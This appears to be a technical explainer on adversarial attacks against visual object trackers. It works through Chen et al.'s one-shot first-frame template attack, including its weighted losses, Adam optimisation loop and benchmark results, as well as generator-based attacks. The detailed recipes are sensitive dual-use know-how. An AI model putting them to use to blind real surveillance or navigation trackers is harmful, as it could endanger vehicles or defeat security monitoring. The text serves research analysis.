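# Template-frame and one-shot adversarial attacks on visual object trackers

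## How a tracker uses its first frame, and why altering it affects every later frame

Single-object tracking is the computer-vision task of following one object through a video. A person or a detector draws a box around the object in the first frame, and the tracker, now usually built around a trained neural network, estimates the object's position and size in each later frame. Surveillance, vehicle navigation and video labelling all use it, often online, meaning that the tracker must produce its estimate for the current frame before later frames arrive. The tracker has no list of object categories, so the object can be anything, and the box in the first frame is the only description of it that the tracker receives.

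An adversarial attack on such a system changes pixels by small, calculated amounts so that the network's output is wrong but a person watching the video notices little. Some attacks change every frame, but the ones described here change only the first frame, or compute one change early and reuse it. In *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention* (2020), Chen, Yan and colleagues altered only the image patch around the target in the first frame of each video. SiamRPN++, one of the most accurate trackers of its day, had kept its box centre within 20 pixels of the true centre in 91.4% of frames on OTB100, a standard set of test videos. The attack reduced this to 33.7%, while random noise on the same patch reduced it only to 85.0%. Altering one frame caused errors in hundreds of unaltered ones because of how these trackers use the first frame.

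### The template and the search region

The simplest tracker of this family is SiamFC, which Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) described in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*. It works on two crops, a template and a search region. The template, or exemplar, z, comes from the first frame and contains the target with a margin of background. For a square target of side a, the margin is a/2 on each side, so the template covers a square of side 2a, which the tracker rescales to 127×127 pixels. The search region, x, comes from the current frame and is centred where the tracker placed the target in the previous frame. It measures 255×255 pixels at the same scale, so it covers roughly 4a by 4a.

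Both crops go through the same convolutional network φ, and this sharing is what the word "Siamese" refers to. The network turns an image into a grid of features, numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern occurs at each place. The template yields a 6×6 grid with 128 features per cell, the search region a 22×22 grid with the same 128. The tracker then slides the small grid over the large one. At each of the 17×17 possible positions it multiplies the overlapping numbers pair by pair and adds up the 4,608 products. This operation is cross-correlation, and it gives a map of scores:

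f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b

Here ∗ stands for the sliding multiplication and b is a constant the network learned in training. The highest score marks the best match. One step on the score map corresponds to eight pixels in the search region, so the tracker uses the distance from the centre of the map to the peak to calculate how far the target has moved since the last frame.

Bertinetto and his co-authors trained φ on pairs of crops from 4,417 videos. They rewarded high scores where the two crops showed the same object and low scores elsewhere, regardless of the kind of object. The weights therefore hold a general measure of visual similarity, and φ(z) holds what is specific to the target. The tracker computes φ(z) once, at the start. Bertinetto and colleagues tried blending in features from later frames, but this gained little, so they left φ(z) fixed. That also saves computation, and SiamFC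 ran at 58 to 86 frames per second.

### Candidate boxes, offsets and the window

SiamFC finds a position but has only a crude way of finding a size: it repeats the search at five slightly different scales. SiamRPN, from Li, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network*, replaced this with candidate boxes. At every position on the map the network starts from k anchors, boxes of preset shapes, and makes two predictions for each. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SiamMask*, set out the arithmetic. One branch of the network gives each anchor two scores, for "object" and "background". The other gives four offsets, which move and stretch the anchor until it fits:

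(T_x − A_x)/A_w, (T_y − A_y)/A_h, ln(T_w/A_w), ln(T_h/A_h)

A is the anchor and T is the target box, x and y are the coordinates of a box's centre, and w and h are its width and height. For example, if an anchor is 64 pixels wide and centred at x = 100, and the network predicts 0.25 for the first offset and 0.2 for the third, the box moves to x = 116 and widens to about 78 pixels.

Both branches correlate template features with search features, so the template affects both where the box goes and how large it is. SiamRPN++ (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the tracker in the opening example, keeps this design but uses a much deeper network. It correlates the two sets of features channel by channel at three depths of the network and combines the results on a 25×25 grid. With five anchors per position, this gives 3,125 candidate boxes in each frame.

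Because objects rarely move far between two frames, trackers add a window to the raw score map before choosing a box. The window is a smooth bump (a cosine or Gaussian curve) that favours candidates near the centre of the search region, and so near the last predicted position. Many trackers also penalise sudden changes in size. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker would do the most harm by making the tracker choose the box farthest from the target, but that the window suppresses this box the most.

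### Trackers built on attention

Newer trackers have largely replaced correlation with attention, the core operation of transformer networks. The network divides the template and search region into small patches and represents each patch as a token, a short list of features. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update a token, the network compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the other tokens' values.

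Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, go through several designs. TransT still extracts features from the two crops in separate streams, then lets each stream attend to itself and to the other. MixFormer mixes them much earlier, inside the feature extractor. It joins the template's keys and values (k_t, v_t) to those of the search region (k_s, v_s) to form a combined set (k_m, v_m), and the search tokens become

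softmax(q_s k_mᵀ / √d) v_m

where q_s holds the queries of the search tokens and d is the length of a key. In its full form MixFormer updates the template tokens from the combined set too. In a cheaper, asymmetric form they attend only to one another:

softmax(q_t k_tᵀ / √d) v_t

That second expression doesn't include the search region, so the template tokens stay the same from frame to frame, much like φ(z) in SiamFC. The search tokens still attend to them in every frame.

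### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

An attack on the template replaces z with z + δ, where δ holds one small number for every colour value of every pixel, or 48,387 numbers for a 127×127 crop in three colours. The perturbation bound ε is the most that any of these values may change on the scale from 0 to 255. Chen et al. set ε to 16, about 6% of the scale, and treat changes of that size as imperceptible. They show example images but report no test with viewers, so this is their judgement. The bound does not limit how many pixels change, so an attack may change every colour value by the full 16.

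In a white-box attack, the attacker has the tracker's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and works from the tracker's outputs, or computes a perturbation on a different tracker and hopes it carries over. White-box access helps less if the tracker has no convenient output to target. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues observe that several attacks on Siamese trackers compute their objective from the candidate boxes and scores, while some newer transformer trackers predict the box directly without exposing such candidates. "White-box" and "black-box" describe only what the attacker knows about the model. For first-frame attacks, it matters at least as much whether the attacker can get altered pixels into the tracker's input, and for how many frames.

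An untargeted attack only has to make the tracker lose the object, while a targeted attack steers the predicted box to a place or along a path the attacker chose.

Two groups have used "one-shot" for different attacks. Chen and his co-authors use it for a template-only attack, which perturbs the target patch in the first frame and leaves every later frame clean. Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, use it for an attack that reuses a perturbation. Their network computes a single perturbation from the template, and the attacker adds it to the search region of every later frame while leaving the template clean. This attacker needs access to the video stream for as long as the attack lasts, whereas Chen's needs to alter only one frame.

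Tracking papers also use "one-shot" in senses unrelated to attacks. The 2018 SiamRPN paper describes ordinary tracking as "local one-shot detection" because the tracker sees a single example of its target. *GOT-10k* (Huang, Zhao and Huang, 2018), a large tracking benchmark, uses "one-shot protocol" for a rule that test videos must show kinds of object absent from the training videos.

### How researchers measure the damage

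Most attack papers run a tracker on a benchmark with and without the attack and compare its ordinary tracking scores. The main scores go back to *Online Object Tracking* (Wu, Lim and Yang, 2013).

Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within a set distance of the true centre, by convention 20 pixels. Wu et al. chose this share over the average distance because a tracker that has lost its target can place its box anywhere, and a few very large errors can then distort the average.

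Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 (no contact) to 1 (identical). The success rate is the share of frames with an overlap above some threshold, often 0.5. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, Wu and colleagues plot the success rate at thresholds from 0 to 1 and rank trackers by the area under that curve, which many papers also call "success". Average overlap, the main score in GOT-10k, is the mean overlap over all frames. It equals the area under the curve because a frame with overlap 0.7 counts as a success at every threshold up to 0.7, and so adds 0.7 divided by the number of frames to the area.

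A frame can count towards precision at 20 pixels but fail at an overlap of 0.5. If a predicted box has the right size but sits 20 pixels to one side of a target 100 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.67 and the frame passes both tests. With a target 40 pixels wide, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.33, so the frame passes only the precision test.

In one-pass evaluation, the tracker gets the true box in the first frame and then runs to the end of the video without help. If it loses the target in frame 30 and never finds it again, every later frame counts against it. This suits template-only attacks, which aim to cause lasting damage. The yearly VOT challenges instead restart the tracker once it strays too far from the target. Their scores are accuracy (average overlap), robustness (based on the number of failures) and expected average overlap, which combines the two. Accuracy alone is misleading.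 Under Nakka and Salzmann's strongest attack on SiamRPN++, it fell only from 0.60 to 0.52, while restarts rose from 69 to 1,669. A restart also gives the tracker a new template, which would end the effect of an attack confined to the old one.

For untargeted attacks, a lower score means a stronger attack. Nakka and Salzmann score targeted attacks by counting the frames in which the predicted centre lies close to the attacker's chosen path, so a higher score means a stronger attack. Scores before and after the attack are safer to compare than stated drops. Chen and his co-authors write that SiamMask's average overlap on GOT-10k decreased by 86.3%, but in their own figures it falls from 64.4% to 55.6%, which is 86.3% of its original value.

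### Why the error comes back in every frame

Suppose the attacker replaces z with z + δ and touches nothing else. Let e be the resulting error in the template features:

e = φ(z + δ) − φ(z)

Correlation only multiplies and adds, so the score map in frame t splits into two parts:

f(z + δ, x_t) = φ(z + δ) ∗ φ(x_t) + b = f(z, x_t) + e ∗ φ(x_t)

The first part is the map that the tracker would have computed without the attack, and the second is the distortion that the attack adds. The error e has no subscript t because the tracker computes it once, in the first frame, and then multiplies it into every search region, even if the later frames are unaltered.

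That does not yet mean the tracker fails in every frame. Let g_t be the search features at the target's position and r_t those at some rival position, perhaps a similar object or a patch of background. Without the attack the target leads by

m_t = ⟨φ(z), g_t − r_t⟩

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying matching numbers and adding them up (the constant b cancels). With the attack, the rival overtakes the target when

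⟨e, r_t − g_t⟩ > m_t

The window raises the right-hand side whenever the rival lies farther from the centre than the target does. The same e can therefore succeed in one frame and fail in the next, depending on what else is in view and how the target looks. The attacker must also choose δ without seeing later frames. But neighbouring frames resemble each other, and the network was trained to give one object similar features over time, so an error that favours the wrong position early in a video has a fair chance of doing so later. The fall from 91.4% to 33.7% suggests that this chance is often good.

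In SiamRPN++, nonlinear layers follow the correlation, so the final score no longer splits neatly into a clean part and a part caused by the altered template. The template features are still fixed, however, so the same feature error enters the correlation in every frame, in both the classification and box regression branches. In MixFormer's asymmetric form, the altered template tokens also supply the same wrong keys and values in every frame, but the softmax recomputes their weights each time. In the full form, the template tokens also attend to the search region, so the feature error varies from frame to frame and only the altered pixels stay the same.

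If the attacker instead adds η to the search region x_t, the tracker uses φ(x_t + η) for that frame only. The next search region comes from a new image, so the scores return to normal unless the attacker alters that one too. Reusing one η avoids computing a new one, but the attacker still has to add it to each search region.

This assumes that the template z stays fixed. Trackers that update their template during the video combine the first view of the target with later ones, and memory-based trackers such as SAM 2 store features of recent frames alongside those of the first. In both cases, the error from an altered first frame may fade or spread.

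### An example with two features

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no real tracker. Suppose that the network computes only two features. The template has features (3, 1), and so does the target in each later frame. A look-alike nearby has (1, 3). The scores are then

target: 3×3 + 1×1 = 10

look-alike: 3×1 + 1×3 = 6

and the tracker stays on the target with a lead of 4. Now an attacker alters the first frame so that the template features move to (2, 2.5). The video after that is untouched, but the scores become

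target: 2×3 + 2.5×1 = 8.5

look-alike: 2×1 + 2.5×3 = 9.5

The tracker picks the look-alike, and the scores are the same in every frame where the target and the look-alike keep those features. Suppose instead that a second attacker leaves the template alone and changes the search region only in frame 2, so that the target's features there become (1, 2). The target's score in that frame drops to 3×1 + 1×2 = 5.

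| Scores (target / look-alike) | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 / 6 | 10 / 6 | 10 / 6 |
| Template altered once | 8.5 / 9.5 | 8.5 / 9.5 | 8.5 / 9.5 |
| Search region altered in frame 2 only | 5 / 6 | 10 / 6 | 10 / 6 |

The direction of the error matters more than its size. The attack moved the template features by (−1, 1.5), a distance of about 1.8. A move of the same length in the direction (1, 1) gives template features of about (4.27, 2.27), which raises both scores by about 5.1 and leaves the target's lead at 4. Random noise mostly produces errors unrelated to the difference between target and rival, which fits the small effect Chen and his co-authors measured.

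The attack can also fail with these numbers. If the search region contains no look-alike, the target's score of 8.5 may still be the highest. If the target turns towards the camera and its features become (4, 1), it scores 10.5, which is again the highest. And if the window adds 2 points to the target because it is closer to the last position, the target outscores the look-alike by 10.5 to 9.5.

### When the tracker crops the wrong place

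The third row of the table implicitly assumes that the target is still inside the search region in frame 3 after the mistake in frame 2. The tracker crops that region around its last predicted position. If that prediction was wrong, the next crop is off-centre, and the window gives more weight to positions near the wrong one.

SiamFC can follow a target that moves up to about one target width per frame. In its rescaled search region a square target is about 64 pixels wide, and the score map reaches 64 pixels from the centre in each direction, in eight steps of eight pixels. If the crop is off by more than one width, no position on the score map lines up with the target, and if it is off by more than two, the target's centre is outside the crop. An attack can build up this error over several frames. Pushing the crop half a width per frame, which is small enough that the window does not suppress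 it, leaves it a width and a half from a stationary target after three frames.

Drift of this kind can follow any successful attack, and may persist even after a per-frame attack on the search region has stopped, but recovery is harder when the template has been altered. Long-term trackers search a wider area when their confidence drops; the ones that Nakka and Salzmann tested go up to 850×850 pixels when it falls below 0.8. A tracker with a clean template can find the target again once the wider crop contains it, but one with an altered template scores the target and the additional distractors in that crop with the same wrong features that made it lose the target.

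## Computing a template perturbation by gradient steps

An attacker who alters only the first frame must choose a perturbation before seeing the rest of the video. Chen and colleagues therefore take both the template and the search region from the first frame. They let the tracker score its candidate boxes and change the template in small gradient steps until the tracker would no longer pick the target in that frame. Then they start the tracker normally with the altered template and leave every other frame unchanged.

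Chen and colleagues describe their method as the first one-shot attack on visual tracking, meaning that it perturbs only the template. Two attacks from 2019, PAT and SPARK, already used repeated gradient steps against trackers, but on the video frames themselves. Chen and colleagues object that such attacks need access to the tracker's weights for as long as they run, and that many forward and backward passes per frame are too slow for live video. Their method also needs the weights and the passes, but only once per video. Nakka and Salzmann wrote at the end of 2020 that existing attacks on trackers all had to perturb every search region to be effective, but Chen and colleagues had published their template-only attack earlier that year.

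The attacker must be present when tracking starts. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking*, a later paper with the same first author, that the one-shot attack cannot be used on a tracker that is already running.

### Simulating the tracker on one image

The attack begins with the template crop z and a search region around the target, twice the size of that crop. The region contains n candidate boxes, x₁ to xₙ, and the tracker gives each one a confidence f(z, xᵢ). The attacker looks for an altered template z* that makes a loss L as small as possible:

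z* = argmin L(z, z*), subject to |z_k − z*_k| ≤ ε for every colour value k

The bound ε is 16, with no limit on how many values change. More recently, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Intensity is Target-Related*, limit the number instead, changing only a sparse set of key pixels in the first frame. They find that the strength an attack needs depends on the target's visual complexity and number of distinct regions.

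The simulation is easier than real tracking, because the search region shows the target exactly as the template does. A perturbation that works there could fail once the target turns or the light changes. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) later tested how much it helps to optimise over future frames as well. It attacked the memory-based tracker SAM 2 by altering only the first frame, with ε = 4. One variant optimised the perturbation on that frame alone, and another also followed the tracker through 20 frames. The single-frame variant reduced a tracking-quality score from 0.836 to 0.131, and the 20-frame variant reduced it to 0.076, so the first frame alone was enough for about 93% of the larger reduction. The tracker and the losses were different from Chen's, so the figure need not hold for Siamese trackers, but it suggests that one image contains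 most of what the attacker needs.

### Why promoting the second-best box fails

An attacker can fool an image classifier by raising the score of the second most likely class until it overtakes the correct one. In a tracker, the second-best candidate is usually almost the same box as the best. In the earlier example, the anchor is 64 pixels wide and centred at x = 100, and its predicted offset of 0.25 moves it to x = 116. The next anchor to the right is centred at x = 108, so a predicted offset of 0.125 would also move it to x = 116. If the attacker raised the second anchor's score above the first's, the tracker would draw the same box. Many anchors in SiamRPN land on the target in this way.

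The box farthest from the target is also a poor choice, because the window suppresses it. Chen and colleagues therefore choose groups of boxes by rank, lowering the confidence of many high-ranked boxes at once and raising that of boxes in the middle of the ranking.

### The batch confidence loss

The attacker first ranks the candidates by their confidence under the clean template. The batch confidence loss is then

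L₁ = Σ (ranks 1 to 45) f(z*, xᵢ) − Σ (ranks 90 to 135) f(z*, xᵢ)

The loss falls when the top 45 boxes lose confidence and when the boxes at ranks 90 to 135 gain it. The boxes in between don't affect the loss. The paper explains 45 as the number of anchors in a 3×3 block of positions (9 × 5). In SiamRPN++, which has 3,125 candidates, 45 boxes are the top 1.4%.

For a tracker that only correlates, the first section's algebra shows what this loss does to the template. Let sᵢ be the search features at candidate i, and e the error in the template features. The confidence of candidate i changes by ⟨e, sᵢ⟩, so

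L₁(z*) = L₁(z) + ⟨e, Σ (ranks 1 to 45) sᵢ − Σ (ranks 90 to 135) sᵢ⟩

For an error e of a given length, the loss falls fastest when e points away from the features of the good boxes and towards those of the middling ones. Such an error helps a rival outscore the target in later frames, provided the features there resemble those in the first frame.

The loss L₁ does not include the four offsets that move and stretch each anchor. If the tracker selected a middle-ranked anchor whose offsets still moved it back to the target, tracking would not suffer. The altered template also enters the box regression branch, so the offsets are likely to go wrong as a side effect.

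Chen and colleagues then give the top 45 boxes unequal weights:

L₁* = Σ (ranks 1 to 45) wᵢ f(z*, xᵢ) − Σ (ranks 90 to 135) f(z*, xᵢ)

wᵢ = 1 / (a + b·tanh(c·dᵢ)), with a = 0.5, b = 1.5 and c = 0.2

Here dᵢ is the distance between box i and the top-ranked box. The form of the weight is adapted from the shrinkage loss, which other researchers had devised for training trackers. Because tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1, the weight starts at 1/a = 2 and falls towards 1/(a + b) = 0.5 as the distance grows. At distance 5, for instance, tanh(0.2 × 5) ≈ 0.76, so the weight is about 1/(0.5 + 1.5 × 0.76) ≈ 0.61.

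| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 2.00 | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

A box right beside the best one therefore counts up to four times as much as a distant one, and the optimiser pushes its score down harder. The definition doesn't specify the unit of d, which determines how quickly this extra weight falls with distance. If d is measured in pixels of the search region, the next position on the score map is eight pixels away and has a weight of 0.53, so the extra weight falls almost entirely on anchors that share a position with the best box. If d is measured in steps on the score map, that neighbour has a weight of 1.26, and the extra weight is spread over several positions.

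### The feature loss

The second loss does not involve candidate boxes at all. It pushes the template's features as far as possible from where they were:

L₂ = −Σ_j ‖φ_j(z*) − φ_j(z)‖₂

The sum runs over the channels j of the network's feature grid. In the earlier notation, the loss increases the length of the error e in each channel, regardless of its direction. This loss was added because an attack that targets particular boxes can fail when the window suppresses them, whereas a general corruption of the features disturbs every candidate.

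This loss has weights as well, one per channel:

L₂* = −Σ_j ‖w′_j (φ_j(z*) − φ_j(z))‖₂

w′_j = 1 / (a′ + b′·tanh(c′·(m_j − m_min))), with a′ = 2, b′ = −1 and c′ = 20

m_j is the average activation of channel j in the clean template, and m_min is the lowest such average over all channels. Because b′ is negative, the weight rises with activation, from 0.5 for the least active channel towards 1 for very active ones. A channel whose average lies 0.05 above the minimum already has a weight of 0.81. The authors' reasoning is that a bounded perturbation can change only so much, and that it will carry over to later frames better if it goes into the channels that respond strongly to this target.

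### The optimisation loop

The complete loss is

L = α·L₁* + β·L₂*

with β = 1 and α between 0.2 and 0.8. The authors set α by experiment, and it varies with the tracker. To minimise L they use Adam, a standard optimiser that bases each step on running averages of the gradient and its square. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Set z* = z. Score the candidates with the clean template and save their ranking.
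2. Score the candidates again with the current z* and sort them.
3. If the box now in first place stood below rank 45 in the saved ranking, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the gradient of L with respect to the template's pixels, take one Adam step, and go back to step 2, up to 100 times.

The learning rate is 0.01, presumably for pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Adam's early steps are about as large as the learning rate, so with this scaling each step equals about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale, and a pixel can reach the bound of 16 in six or seven steps. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, 100 steps would move them by only about 1.

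At the start of the attack, z* equals z, so the feature distance is at its minimum of zero and gives no direction for the first step. In the combined loss, the confidence term provides that direction. A run on the feature loss alone needs a small initial perturbation, which the published algorithm does not include.

The stopping rule checks only ranks. The box that stood at rank 46 may overlap the target heavily, and the loop ends as soon as such a box gets ahead, however small its lead. A perturbation that barely succeeds in the first frame may fail in a later frame where the target scores higher. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of steps or the size of the final lead, so it is hard to say whether a stricter rule would have made the attack stronger.

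### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments covered SiamFC, SiamRPN, SiamMask and two versions of SiamRPN++, one built on the 50-layer network ResNet-50 and one on the much lighter MobileNet-v2. The control was random noise on the same patch of the first frame. The cells below give the clean score, the score with noise and the score under attack, in per cent, each averaged over five runs.

| Tracker | OTB100, precision | LaSOT, precision | GOT-10k, average overlap |
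|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 76.5 / 73.4 / 27.1 | 34.4 / 33.7 / 12.0 | 53.8 / 50.2 / 34.6 |
| SiamRPN | 87.6 / 83.1 / 27.8 | 42.4 / 42.2 / 10.8 | 60.8 / 56.1 / 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 91.4 / 85.0 / 33.7 | 50.2 / 49.3 / 12.2 | 65.1 / 65.0 / 31.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | 86.4 / 80.7 / 35.3 | 45.5 / 45.5 / 11.4 | 64.1 / 61.0 / 39.4 |
| SiamMask | 83.7 / 83.6 / 65.0 | 46.3 / 46.0 / 34.3 | 64.4 / 64.1 / 55.6 |

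On OTB100, the attack lowered the precision of four of the five trackers by 49 to 60 points, while noise lowered it by 3 to 6.4 points for the same four. On LaSOT, noise made a difference of less than one point. The optimised pattern clearly matters far more than the presence of a disturbance. However, the paper does not report how strong the noise was, and if it stayed well below the bound of 16, the control understates the effect noise can have.

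In the GOT-10k results, SiamRPN and SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 have identical scores under attack, with an average overlap of 31.2 and a success rate of 26.5 at an overlap of 0.5, although their clean scores differ by several points. This may be a copying error. The error already noted for SiamMask, where the text gives the share of the score that remains after the attack as the decrease, also affects the other four trackers, and the text swaps the two versions of SiamRPN++. Recomputed from the scores, the relative losses are 35.7% for SiamFC, 48.7% for SiamRPN, 52.1% for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, 38.5% for the MobileNet version and 13.7% for SiamMask.

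Average overlap equals the area under the success curve, so the same calculation works for OTB100 and LaSOT and allows the three benchmarks to be compared.

| Share of overlap score lost | GOT-10k | OTB100 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 35.7% | 44.1% | 52.6% |
| SiamRPN | 48.7% | 69.4% | 66.1% |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 52.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet-v2) | 38.5% | 60.3% | 67.5% |
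| SiamMask | 13.7% | 25.5% | 20.2% |

All five trackers' scores fell least on GOT-10k, which consists of short clips, and three trackers' scores fell most on LaSOT, which consists of long videos. We would expect this if trackers rarely recover a lost target, since a longer video then contains more frames after the loss. But the benchmarks differ in other ways too, and the paper reports only whole-video scores, not the scores by frame number that would show when the failures began.

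### Why some trackers suffered less

SiamMask was the most robust tracker throughout. On OTB100 it lost 18.7 points of precision, while SiamRPN and the two versions of SiamRPN++ lost 51 to 60. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SiamMask's additional segmentation branch, which labels the target pixel by pixel and, they argue, makes the network learn more robust features. They did not test this, and there is at least one other possible explanation. SiamMask can derive its box from the predicted mask. If the tracker selects a slightly displaced candidate, the mask at that position may still cover the real target, and the box drawn around it will be nearly right. An attack that only changes the ranking of candidates close to the target would then have little effect.

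They also call SiamFC robust, which they attribute to underfitting and to its having in effect a single anchor. Its overlap scores support this, falling 44% on OTB100 against 60% or more for SiamRPN and SiamRPN++. Its precision does not, since it fell by 65% of its original value, slightly more than that of either version of SiamRPN++. SiamFC's lack of a regression branch could explain both results, because the altered template can send the box to the wrong place but cannot stretch or shrink it much. The choice of ranks may also matter. SiamFC has only 289 positions at each scale, so if the attack used the same ranks for it, it was suppressing about a sixth of the map and raising the scores of boxes ranked almost halfway down the list.

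Their claim that SiamRPN++ is harder to attack than SiamRPN has weaker support. On OTB100, SiamRPN lost 68% of its precision and SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 lost 63%, but on LaSOT, SiamRPN lost 74.5% and SiamRPN++ lost 75.7%.

A similar attack on drone footage gives better support. Jiang and Yin (2023), in *Attention-Enhanced One-Shot Attack against Single Object Tracking*, also perturbed only the template, using similar confidence and feature losses. They added one loss that makes the tracker take in background around the target and another that keeps the altered image looking natural. SiamRPN's precision fell from 79.3% to 25.6%, about as far as in Chen's experiments. SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 fell only from 79.8% to 54.7%, less than half the drop Chen and colleagues found on OTB100. With the shallower AlexNet, SiamRPN++ fell further, from 77.4% to 42.6%. Depth cannot be the whole explanation,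 since the light MobileNet version held up best, keeping 57.4%. The large drop for SiamRPN++ on OTB100 therefore does not carry over in full to other videos and versions of the attack.

### What each loss contributes

To test what each part of their method contributes, Chen and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 using each loss alone and in combination, with and without the weights.

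| Loss | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.4 | 69.6 |
| Random noise | 85.0 | 64.9 |
| L₁ (confidence) | 38.8 | 29.1 |
| L₁* (confidence, weighted) | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| L₂ (features) | 38.7 | 27.7 |
| L₂* (features, weighted) | 34.3 | 25.6 |
| L₁ + L₂ | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| L₁* + L₂* | 33.7 | 25.2 |

Either loss alone produces most of the full method's drop in precision. The unweighted confidence loss lowers precision by 52.6 points, compared with 57.7 for the full method. The channel weights add 4.4 points to the drop from the feature loss, and the distance weights add 1.7 to the drop from the confidence loss. Adding the ranked-box component to the weighted feature loss lowers precision by a further 0.6 points and success by 0.4. These results are averages of five runs with no reported spread, so differences this small may be chance.

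The feature loss does surprisingly well, given that it controls only the length of e. The two-feature example showed that a long error in the wrong direction can leave the target's lead unchanged. The loss probably works because gradient steps find changes to which the network is very sensitive, and these move the features much farther than similarly visible noise would. In a grid with many channels, such a large error is unlikely to affect the target and all its rivals equally, so some rival usually gets ahead.

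The near-equality of the two losses does not seem to be general. In the ablation by Jiang and Yin, also on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, the clean tracker had a precision of 79.8%, and random noise left 77.1%. Single losses left between 57.4% and 74.6%, so the weakest did hardly more than noise. Their full combination left 54.7%. They also adapted two general-purpose attacks from image classification. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, left 71.8%, and the iterative method of Carlini and Wagner left 59.3%. On plain SiamRPN, these two attacks trailed by a wider gap, leaving 56.2% and 47.9% against 25.6% for Jiang and Yin's own losses.

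### Which trackers the method fits

The two losses have different requirements. The confidence loss needs a list of scored candidates to rank and gradients from those scores back to the template's pixels. Anchor-based Siamese trackers provide both. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues did not test Chen's attack, but they did test SPARK and RTAA, whose losses use candidates' offsets as well as their scores. In white-box form, neither could be applied to four of their seven trackers: the transformer trackers ROMTrack and MixFormerM, a version of MixFormer that also outputs a mask, and the convolutional trackers DiMP and PrDiMP. MixFormer, for example, outputs one box and one score, so there are no candidates to rank. Chen's loss uses scores but not offsets, so a tracker that computes a map of scores for the target's centre, as ROMTrack does, could in principle still provide a ranking.

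The feature loss needs only template features and their gradients, and on SiamRPN++ it achieved nearly the full effect by itself, so it is easier to adapt to other trackers than the rest of the method. In MixFormer's asymmetric form, the attacker can push the template tokens away from their clean values, just as with φ(z). In its full form, the attacker can push only the token values computed with the first frame's own search region. DiMP has no template and search region in this sense, so the loss would need a different set of features.

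Chen and colleagues tested none of these designs. They also left out trackers that update themselves during the video, assuming without testing that these are easier to attack. Gebremedhin and colleagues report that attack objectives developed for Siamese trackers do not readily transfer to SAM 2. They kept the idea of altering only the first frame, for which they cite Chen's paper, but replaced the candidate ranking and the plain feature distance with losses built on SAM 2's masks and features.

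## Networks trained to perturb the template in a single pass

Chen and colleagues compute a new template perturbation for each video, which can take 100 forward and backward passes through the tracker. An attacker can do most of this work in advance by training a generator, a network that takes a clean template and returns a perturbation for it. The attacker trains the generator on a large collection of videos while keeping the tracker's weights fixed. Perturbing the template of a new video then takes one forward pass through the generator.

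The two approaches solve different minimisation problems:

per video: δ = argmin_δ L(z + δ; x₁)

generator: θ* = argmin_θ (average over training videos) L(z + G_θ(z); x₁, …, x_N)

G_θ is the generator with weights θ, x₁ to x_N are search regions from one training video, and L is any loss that falls as the tracker does worse. The per-video attacker solves for the perturbation directly, while the generator attacker trains a network that then computes δ = G_θ*(z) for videos outside the training set.

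Chen's optimiser uses only the first frame to attack the template, whereas a generator is trained on complete videos, so its weights can adapt to frames in which the target has turned or the light has changed. However, the generator must use the same weights for every target, and it produces its perturbation once, without checking that it works on the video at hand. Chen's loop checks after each step whether the tracker's choice has changed, and continues if it hasn't.

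In 2021 Chen and colleagues tested a generator that perturbs search regions against SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The generator took 2.25 milliseconds, while three iterative attacks took 1.22 to 1.26 seconds each. That is about 37 frames at 30 frames per second, too slow to attack every frame of live video. The generator also did more damage, cutting precision on OTB100 to 10.5%, compared with 44.8% for the best iterative attack. Speed matters less for a template-only attacker, who computes the perturbation only once. The more important advantage is that the attacker needs the tracker's weights for training but has no contact with the tracker during the attack, which Chen and colleagues call a "semi white-box" attack.

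### Training the Cooling-Shrinking generator

*Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) targets SiamRPN++ with one generator design, trained separately for templates and search regions. The paper sets out the training loop for search regions and describes the template version as quite similar. The template version swaps the roles of the template and the search region.

1. Take the template from the first frame of a training video, and up to 15 search regions from the same video.
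2. Run the clean template and the search regions through the frozen tracker and save the score maps.
3. Pass the template through the generator, add the output to the template, and run the tracker again on the same clean search regions.
4. Compute the loss from the new maps, the saved maps and the size of the perturbation, then adjust the generator's weights with Adam to reduce it.

Yan and colleagues trained on every tenth frame of videos from GOT-10k, a dataset with more than 10,000 videos and more than 500 object classes. They cropped each search region around the target's true position in the previous frame, as a tracker would if it had not yet lost the target.

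The generator is a U-Net, which repeatedly shrinks an image's feature grid and then enlarges it to produce an output the size of its input. This works best when the side length is a power of two, so the attack pads the 127×127 template to 128×128 and crops the output back to 127×127.

The loss in this design penalises the difference between the clean and altered images instead of imposing a bound ε, and the attacker makes the change less visible by raising the weight of that penalty. The generator's perturbations are therefore not matched in strength with those from Chen's optimiser, which has a bound of 16. Yan and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered images from clean ones, and found that the penalty made it unnecessary.

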